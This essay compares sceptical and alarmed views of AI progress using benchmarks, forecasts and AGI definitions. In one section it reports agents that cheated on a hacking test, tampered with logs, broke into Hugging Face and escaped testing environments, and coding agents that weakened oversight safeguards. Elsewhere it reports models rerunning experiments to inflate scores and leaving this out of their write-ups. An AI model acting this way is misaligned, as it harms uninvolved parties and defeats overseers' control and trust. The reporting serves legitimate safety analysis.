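Results on ordinary office work are very different. The research group Epoch AI tests models on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standards it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models tested, including the newer versions of both, met the standard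 for an employee.

A score of 65% means that a model met about two thirds of the marking criteria, which is not the same as doing two thirds of the job. If a research plan is well written and clearly laid out but asks a question that the available data can't answer, somebody has to start again. The Tool view predicts this sort of gap between solving a well-defined problem and doing a job. Someone who holds the Threat view can point out that when an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own work in February, AI failed every task. The two results are hard to compare, because a model can meet many criteria and still fail every task.

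### AI that does AI research

AI research matters more to the dispute than office work because both sides treat automating that research as a possible turning point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how much the company's agents help its own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures, estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help.

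| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. If they learned which tasks agents are good at and delegated more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. If they came to trust the agents with harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement. The estimates also cover only delegated tasks, and research consists of many tasks in a row. If a project needed five tasks and an agent had an independent 46% chance of completing each, it would finish the project unaided only about 2% of the time.

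Agents that need this much help can still be very valuable. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to keep the agents.

Epoch AI tested something closer to a whole project by asking two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of training AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers compared their work with a recent method invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip, no internet access, and the goal of beating a strong older method. Sol's invention achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but only 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's invention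 didn't help at all.

Epoch then tried two newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training, and also gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper. None of them matched the paper's result. So the models had trouble carrying out a known method as well as coming up with one.

This test is demanding and perhaps unfair. The human method is a published success, and nobody knows how many researchers tried to improve on the older method and failed. It is also only one method, and a different choice might have suited the models better.

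Kapoor and Narayanan ran a similar study with a larger team, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to write down their research questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims on the first day. When their own automated reviews pointed out problems, they added caveats instead of changing course.

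Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge their study's weaknesses. They had only two papers, the reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions, and both men are known for a particular position in this debate. One commenter adds that the study tested the software around the model as well as the model. Better software might fix some failures, such as bad budgeting, even if the model didn't improve.

People who hold the Tool view combine these results with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If AI makes half of AI research 100 times faster, for example, the research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. With 90% of the work sped up that much, it goes about 9 times as fast, and with 99%, about 50 times.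 Kapoor and Narayanan can therefore accept that agents are already very useful and still expect no explosion, as long as enough of the work remains beyond what agents can do.

Other people look at the same formula and worry about how quickly the share is growing. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May that AI could already automate a major component of AI research. His evidence included a score of 93.9% on a standard test of repairing software. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that the acceleration of AI research was creating new dangers. He called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, just as OpenAI was publishing its account of how much faster AI had made its research.

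Each side can accept the other's numbers. Owen and Bye conclude both that AI is "far from automating AI R&D" and that its progress has been "exceptionally fast". The Tool view relies on the first conclusion and the Threat view on the second.

### Slow adoption, except at AI companies

The figures on business use seem to support the Tool view. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a *Fortune* article from December 2026, reports Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share no higher than before. Narayanan's comparison of AI with electricity predicts something like this, since many firms bought electric motors but few rebuilt their factories.

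Hong and colleagues call the mismatch between rising test scores and modest economic effects a "productivity paradox", and they partly blame the tests. Developers often design benchmarks to measure improvement over the last model rather than to compare AI with people. Companies also sometimes train their models specifically to do well on the tests.

The two adoption figures have problems too. A share of businesses gives a bakery the same weight as a bank. The share of companies that report some effect can stay flat while the effect grows at each of them. And if every firm in an industry saves money with AI, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, so that profits hardly change. Still, one would not expect these figures if firms could already buy software that does most of their employees' work.

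People who hold the Threat view judge adoption by what AI companies do, not by the average business. The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on AI companies using their own models, and they are adopting them very quickly. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day, more than double September's figure. Some of this growth came from switching to more expensive models, and heavy spending doesn't prove good results, but it is hard to call this slow adoption.

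So adoption is slow in most of the economy and fast at the companies that build AI. Both sides can agree on that and on the data behind it. They need to settle the causal question of whether fast adoption at AI companies can have drastic effects without adoption across the wider economy.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to work out what the agents had done and why, and reported on their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the safety researcher who questioned the wording of the 2023 forecasts.

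*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI was running separately, used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. The campaign against Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) puts the number of recovered actions at about 17,600, or nearly three a minute, day and night, which is far too many for a person to approve one by one.

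One reading is that the incident was an ordinary security failure. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls it a systems problem more than an alignment problem. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test in an environment from which they could reach outside systems, so it is not very surprising that some of them hacked one. Haldar wants the incident written up like an air-crash report, and he complains that Patel's account describes the agents as "giddy with excitement". Dubach also wants to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed. After the year's incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had overestimated how much care companies take, which fits this reading too.

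Cotra reads the incident as an early case of lost control. In 2022 she imagined how an AI trained to please its evaluators might turn on them. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last one we get. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who say better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. On this reading, the worrying part is that the agents pursued a high score by means their makers didn't intend and recruited one another to help. Christiano expects agents trained on rewards to behave this way.

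Haldar is right about the language, because calling an agent giddy assumes we know what, if anything, was driving it. But "tried to tamper with logs" simply describes behaviour, and would be just as appropriate in an air-crash report.

The two readings are compatible explanations of the break-in, since either better barriers or agents with no tendency to cheat would have prevented it. The two sides disagree about which remedy will keep working as agents improve, and neither is obviously safe. A barrier that stops this year's agents may not stop next year's, and training that punishes cheating may remove only the cheating that somebody notices.

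The agents' apparent aim, to earn marks on a test, also supports each side a little. That is far from trying to rule the world, but it was enough to lead them to attack a company that had nothing to do with the test.

More facts would help in choosing between the two readings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators should find out after such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The ordinary reading would gain support if investigators traced the cheating to a few badly graded training tasks and it disappeared everywhere once OpenAI had corrected them. Evidence for the other reading would be retrained agents that behaved well in tests but cheated again when they had reason to think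 nobody was watching, or similar agents that got round their limits during routine work unrelated to hacking.

There is some evidence of that last kind. OpenAI said two of its internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, EconoTimes reports. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments. Repeated escapes are harder to blame on one careless mistake, but they could still result from one company's careless habits. It would be useful to know how often similar agents escape at companies with stricter security.

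### Low risk because the models are weak

Anthropic published its own assessment of such dangers in August 2026. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* says the 186-page report covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

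Someone who holds the Tool view can take this as support for a calm approach, since the present danger is small and companies have time to improve their controls before they need to rely on them. But Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people can control capable AI with good engineering, not that AI is safe because it is weak. METR's review gives little credit to the engineering done so far.

The review fits the Threat view better. People who hold that view have always said that methods which seem to work on weak systems may not be what is keeping us safe. If the systems' weakness is the main protection, each more capable model reduces it. But the review doesn't support the idea that today's models are about to take over. Anyone who cites the Hugging Face attack as proof that control is already lost would have to explain why evaluators as worried as METR's still judged the risk from Anthropic's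 models to be low.

### Facts that are still in dispute

The two sides disagree about how well benchmarks predict what AI can do at work. Much of the argument concerns METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", but argues against relying on it. The measure is based on software tasks, but people often cite it as a sign that AI will soon replace office workers in general.

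Researchers could settle much of this by checking, over several generations of models, whether gains on the benchmark come with similar gains on work like Epoch's. They may not have long to do it, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Reliability is a second open question, because OpenAI's success rates don't show whether agents fail predictably or at random, a distinction Narayanan's team drew. The rates range from 25% to 79% depending on the type of work, which suggests that failures are at least partly predictable, but each rate is an average and could hide random failures. A company could find out cheaply by giving an agent the same task many times. The answer would matter to both sides, because agents that fail predictably are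 easier to supervise and more useful for speeding up research.

It is much harder to establish whether misbehaviour reflects goals. In Epoch's experiment, both models repeated almost identical training runs so that a lucky result would make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. According to the records, both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Yet Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or mere incoherence. People who hold the Tool view can see it as the work of an unreliable research assistant, and those who hold the Threat view as a small deception.

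The agents in Kapoor and Narayanan's study left more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI already has a general drive to gain resources. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, persisted for days. The difference may be that the hacking test had a score, while the research questions had no automatic grader. If so, current agents pursue something like high scores when scores are available, rather than power in general. That would fit both Christiano's theory about what training rewards and Kapoor and Narayanan's view that agents do best where a computer can check the result. But the two groups of agents used different software on very different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better experiment would give the same agents the same open-ended job twice,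 once with a score and once without, to test whether they break more rules when they are scored.

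## How much of the dispute is about how soon

"How soon" can mean when very capable AI will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, or how long society will take to change in response. People who draw opposite lessons from the same proof or the same break-in may therefore differ about more than whether dangerous AI will come soon or late.

Dan Williams (2026) draws similar distinctions in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He writes that many people in AI safety believe that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each claim combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast, and a person can accept one claim and reject the next. Someone might expect AI to take over AI research in 2028 but think the gains will run out within a year. Someone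 else might expect superintelligence in 2030 but think hospitals will look much the same in 2040.

### When very capable AI will arrive

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel to forecast the year in which more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in "every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

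The *AI 2027* team has also forecast other events, giving dates for strong AGI in its joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecasts an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In November, Kokotajlo discussed his latest views with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects superintelligence the same year.

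| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the panel, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | "Full automation" | 2040 |
| Lifland, November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2035 |
| Larsen, November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2033 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 |
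| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 2027 |

The panel's dates make AGI look closer than the panel thinks it is, because they apply only if the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% lowers these to roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so someone who gave all the median answers wouldn't think AGI more likely than not until some time between 2050 and 2065.

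On the other hand, the panel's forecasts may already be out of date. The panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics. It also forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. More than 80% of the expected rise had therefore happened with over seven months of the year left.

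The *AI 2027* team's dates have moved in both directions. When they published the scenario in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were both 2031, so all three thought 2027 was on the early side. By November 2025 their medians had moved two to four years later. In early 2026, after coding agents improved faster than they expected, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the team issued another update in November, when many other people also reconsidered their dates in response to a report by METR.

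Other forecasters have changed their dates in the same way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks people who have published several forecasts, though it calls its common definition of AGI "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. Most who changed their forecasts during 2025 moved them later, and everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. When dates move by years within a few months, a gap of two or three years between forecasters means little. The gap between Kokotajlo and the panel is over 20 years, which is too large to attribute to recent news.

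### Dates for different events

Some of the spread in the table exists because the forecasters are dating different events. Around the end of 2025, Lifland's median was early 2032 for an automated coder and 2035 for strong AGI, so the choice of event changed his date by about three years. Kokotajlo expected the two in late 2029 and 2030, so the choice changed his date by about a year at most.

A forecast can also change because the forecaster revises what they think the event requires. Kokotajlo used to think that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years of human work, and in early 2026 he lowered this to one year. He also estimated that time horizons were doubling every four months. If that rate held, going from one year to three would take about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months, so the lower requirement accounts for perhaps a third of the change in his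 date.

Erdil's forecasts are probably not another example, though they look like one. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his earlier median as 2055 to 2060 for the year when US economic growth passes 5%. An economy that no longer depends on human labour should be able to grow quickly, so it would be odd to expect full automation in 2040 but not 5% growth until 15 years later. Unless "full automation" covers only some kinds of work, he has probably changed his mind as well as the event he is forecasting.

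The faster someone expects AI to improve, the fewer years they will put between two milestones. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI has automated AI research, many of its present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will disappear relatively quickly, so almost any definition of AGI gives him nearly the same date. Someone who expects slower progress could accept his date for automated research and still expect AI to take decades more to master the last few occupations, which the panel's definition requires. The different definitions therefore explain a large part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 only if Kokotajlo is wrong about how fast AI will improve after it automates research.

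### How fast AI would improve afterwards

Erdil says his main disagreement with both Kokotajlo and Christiano is over the "software-only singularity", in which the research loop runs on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. Each generation of AI would use the same resources more efficiently to make the next, until perhaps ten years of progress took six months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%.

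This is a disagreement about causes, and many of the disagreements about dates follow from it. If Erdil came to believe that the loop would work with a fixed stock of chips, his date for full automation would presumably move much closer to Kokotajlo's. Patel has made a similar revision to his own forecast. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had watched AI advance in fields where a computer can check the answers, and concluded that AI research would be automated soon and that this would compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

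The gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo is small compared with those in many disputes about AI. They agreed that the difference in their probabilities wasn't huge, and that society needs a serious plan on either estimate. But agreeing on a date wouldn't settle their disagreements about how well AI systems would treat people they vastly outnumber and outthink, and how reassuring it is that current models mostly seem nice.

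In the 2023 collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to imagine that, by 2030, an AI had written software better than itself at writing AI software, without being asked, and had put it to use without permission. They compared one participant from the middle of each group. The sceptic thought the scenario 10% likely, and the concerned participant 75%. If it happened, the sceptic would put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the concerned participant at 10%. If it didn't happen, their figures would be about 0.10% and 6%. Either way, the concerned participant's estimate would be at least 60 times the sceptic's.

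### How long society would take to change

Economists have a similar argument about jobs and growth, and some of them have measured how much of it concerns timing. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030 and asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the US economy in each. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

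Even in that scenario, economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. They expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, down from 62% now. Those would be large changes, but the US had similar growth after the Second World War. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, and less from different beliefs about how soon it would exist.

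This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's abilities and its effects are separate questions. It is weaker evidence about control, because someone can forecast growth and employment without considering whether AI will obey its makers. Someone who imagines the rapid scenario in 2030 also may not have thought about what that AI would become over the next 20 years.

Large effects could also come before AGI. On average, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AI a 35% chance of having an impact comparable to electricity's by 2040, and another 35% chance of a bigger one, like that of agriculture or even the rise of humans. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039. The comparison is rough because the impact figures are averages and the AGI figure comes from medians, but some experts seem to expect enormous changes from AI that doesn't meet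 the panel's definition of AGI.

Fast change isn't necessarily dangerous either. The 2023 participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. But within each group, participants disagreed about whether such growth would make a catastrophe more likely. Ten of the 22 thought it would, and eight thought it would make one less likely. Some argued that such growth would show people had found a way to control very powerful AI.

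### Where the two camps expected the same things

If the dispute were mainly about how soon AI will become very capable, the two sides should make different predictions for the next few years. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop to look for such differences. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended. According to Asterisk, they were all surprised that in two days they could not find near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed. They still disagreed "wildly" about the long term. Carlini then brought the two groups together to write the joint essay, which appeared that November.

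In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team agree that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI learns to do one task, the people who used to do it can probably move to another. Strong AGI would remove that option, because it would also be better than people at moving to new tasks. That is why even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the world would not be normal if strong AGI came into use within a decade. The *AI 2027* team add that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it spent years matching top people at most jobs before it could match them at nearly all.

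They jointly forecast that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025. People would still do most jobs, strong AGI would probably not have arrived, and AI would not be able to "independently discover new science". The *AI 2027* team only barely agreed with this forecast. None of the writers would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

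Events in 2026 have overtaken some of these forecasts. The writers expected AI to still be incapable of independent discovery at a date more than two years after Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. How independent Claude was of Alpöge is debatable, and mathematics has no slow laboratory experiments, but the forecast now looks far too cautious for mathematics at least. The writers also expected that AI wouldn't be able to operate on its own for long periods before strong AGI, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept going for more than four days.

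Other parts have held up. People still do most jobs, and most US businesses don't use AI. The forecast that AI would match human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years also looks sound. Both sides signed the forecasts that failed, so the failures don't clearly favour either, although the *AI 2027* team had said faster progress was plausible.

They no longer agree about the next few years. In November 2025, Kokotajlo accepted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later he expected superintelligence in 2027, while Narayanan still expected the near-term form of self-improvement to bring gains mainly on tasks whose results a computer can check.

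### Separating the date from the danger

The economics writer Noah Smith has listened to many arguments about whether an intelligence explosion is near. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he says he increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have about AI safety. The 2023 collaboration lets us test a version of that doubt with some arithmetic.

Suppose that AI can cause an existential catastrophe only after it becomes powerful, meaning better than people at mental work in over 95% of economically relevant fields. The chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is then the chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100, multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it causes a catastrophe by then.

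- The median sceptic gave powerful AI a 90% chance and catastrophe a 0.12% chance. Dividing 0.12% by 0.90 gives a risk of about 0.13% once powerful AI exists.
- The median concerned participant gave powerful AI an 88% chance and catastrophe a 20% chance. Dividing 20% by 0.88 gives a risk of about 23%.

The concerned group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is about 170 times the sceptics' estimate. Disagreement over whether powerful AI will arrive explains none of this gap, because the sceptics thought its arrival slightly more likely than the concerned group did. If the concerned group adopted the sceptics' 90% estimate of arrival, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 20% to about 20.5%.

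The calculation has weaknesses. Medians don't multiply exactly, since the person with the median forecast on one question may not have it on another. A chance "by 2100" also doesn't show when in the century people expect powerful AI to arrive. If the risk were spread evenly over time, and the concerned group expected 55 years of powerful AI before 2100 while the sceptics expected ten, the shorter exposure would cut a 23% risk to about 5%, still more than 30 times the sceptics' figure.

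A more serious problem is that powerful AI, by this definition, falls short of superintelligence. An AI could beat people in 96% of fields and still depend on them in the rest. If the danger begins only when AI is far ahead in everything, the calculation counts from too early a date, and the sceptics may believe that the dangerous kind of AI is centuries away.

There is good evidence that some sceptics differ from the concerned group over timing. The sceptics' median date for AI to displace humans was 2450, against the concerned group's 2045. One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James, said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He thought it would take longer to build superintelligence, more time for it to become misaligned, and then a long time for it to try to kill everyone. The groups' forecasts for a wider set of bad outcomes,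 including big falls in population or wellbeing, also differ most in their timing.

| When the first such outcome happens | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because medians don't have to add up.)

This is the strongest evidence that the dispute is about timing, but the wider set of outcomes mixes different dangers. For example, the median sceptic gave a 4% chance that people misusing AI would cause a large drop in wellbeing by 2100, twice the concerned group's 2%. A sceptic can expect people to do serious harm using AI as a tool and still reject the Threat view. The outcome closest to that view is an AI intentionally causing human extinction by 2100. The sceptics' median for this was 0.02% and the concerned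 group's was 12%, a 600-fold gap.

The displacement dates allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap timing could explain. Suppose each group thought displacement equally likely in every year, with a 50% chance by its median date. The sceptics would then give it about a 12% chance by 2100, and the concerned group about 91%. If catastrophe requires displacement, dividing as before gives a risk of catastrophe once AI has displaced people of about 1% for the sceptics and 22% for the concerned group. On these assumptions, timing accounts for a roughly eightfold difference, and the danger after displacement for a further 22-fold. For timing to explain the whole gap, the sceptics would have to put the chance of displacement by 2100 at about one in 200. Some may, since three of the 11 answered "never", presumably meaning that displacement was less likely than not by any date.

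Even the eightfold difference is only partly about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked why there would be such a long delay between powerful AI and displacement, some sceptics answered that people might choose not to deploy the AI widely. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, whether because of cost, coordinated human decisions or some other reason, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. Other sceptics expected AI to remain more like a tool than an agent, or thought that human institutions or other AI systems would control it. Someone who expects people to stay in charge will give a late date for AI to replace them, so their late date is a result of the Tool view rather than a reason for it.

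Timing therefore explains some of the dispute, but much less than the four-century gap suggests. An early date for strong AGI would change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds, but a late date would do much less to change Yudkowsky's, because his argument hardly depends on when superintelligence arrives.

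## What counts as general intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their view fails if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade, so it matters whether anyone could tell that AGI had arrived. In September 2026 two executives said it already had. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary computer programs directly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

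Neither man gave a test for AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The Next Web (2026) points out that Huang had sold OpenAI the chips it used to train Astra and was replying to the man whose company built the data centre. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* that Huang had also said in March that AGI "has already been achieved", that time relying on a test about a company worth $1 billion. If he was right in March, AGI can't have first arrived in September.

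A company that sells an AI system can still be right that the system is generally intelligent. But checking the claim requires a definition of general intelligence, and the main definitions measure very different things.

### What the definitions measure

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for the intelligence of any agent, whether human, animal or machine:

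Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from what it has seen so far.
- E is the set of all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate, including the rewards they give the agent.
- μ is one of those environments, such as a maze or a card game.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
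- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, halving the weight for every extra bit needed to describe the environment. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one about one in a million. A program that plays perfect chess and fails at everything else scores almost nothing, because chess is a single environment and not an especially simple one.

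Nobody can calculate this score, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can find K(μ) for all of them. The weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions, and Jan Leike and Hutter later showed that an odd choice of language can give an unintelligent agent a very high score. The formula has no threshold either, so it could rank two agents but couldn't show that one had become "general". It does make precise the idea that intelligence means success across many environments.

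François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that success at a task measures skill rather than intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. If two people play the piano equally well, but one needed 100 lessons and the other 1,000, the first is the better learner. Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does.

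Besides the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor raised, OpenAI's economic standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work has an unstable threshold. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If AI made translation almost free, translation would soon be a tiny part of the economy, and mastering it would count for little toward the standard.

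*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies systems as narrow or general and rates how well they perform compared with people. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches at least the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches at least the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The paper treats autonomy separately, since people may choose to limit how much a very capable system does on its own.

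The most detailed proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the total.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
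|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total depends on the weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues admit that theirs are one choice among many. If the three most academic abilities (knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) made up half the score and the other seven shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would get about 68%. But a system that scores zero on any ability included in the total cannot reach 100%, whatever the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a system with 90% could have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile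 of scores along with the total.

The profile, unlike Legg and Hutter's formula, is tied to human beings, and it is stricter than the standard people usually apply to one another. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events, yet he scored above average on intelligence tests. He would do very badly on one of the ten abilities, but few people would say he lacked general intelligence.

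### GPT-6 Astra against the definitions

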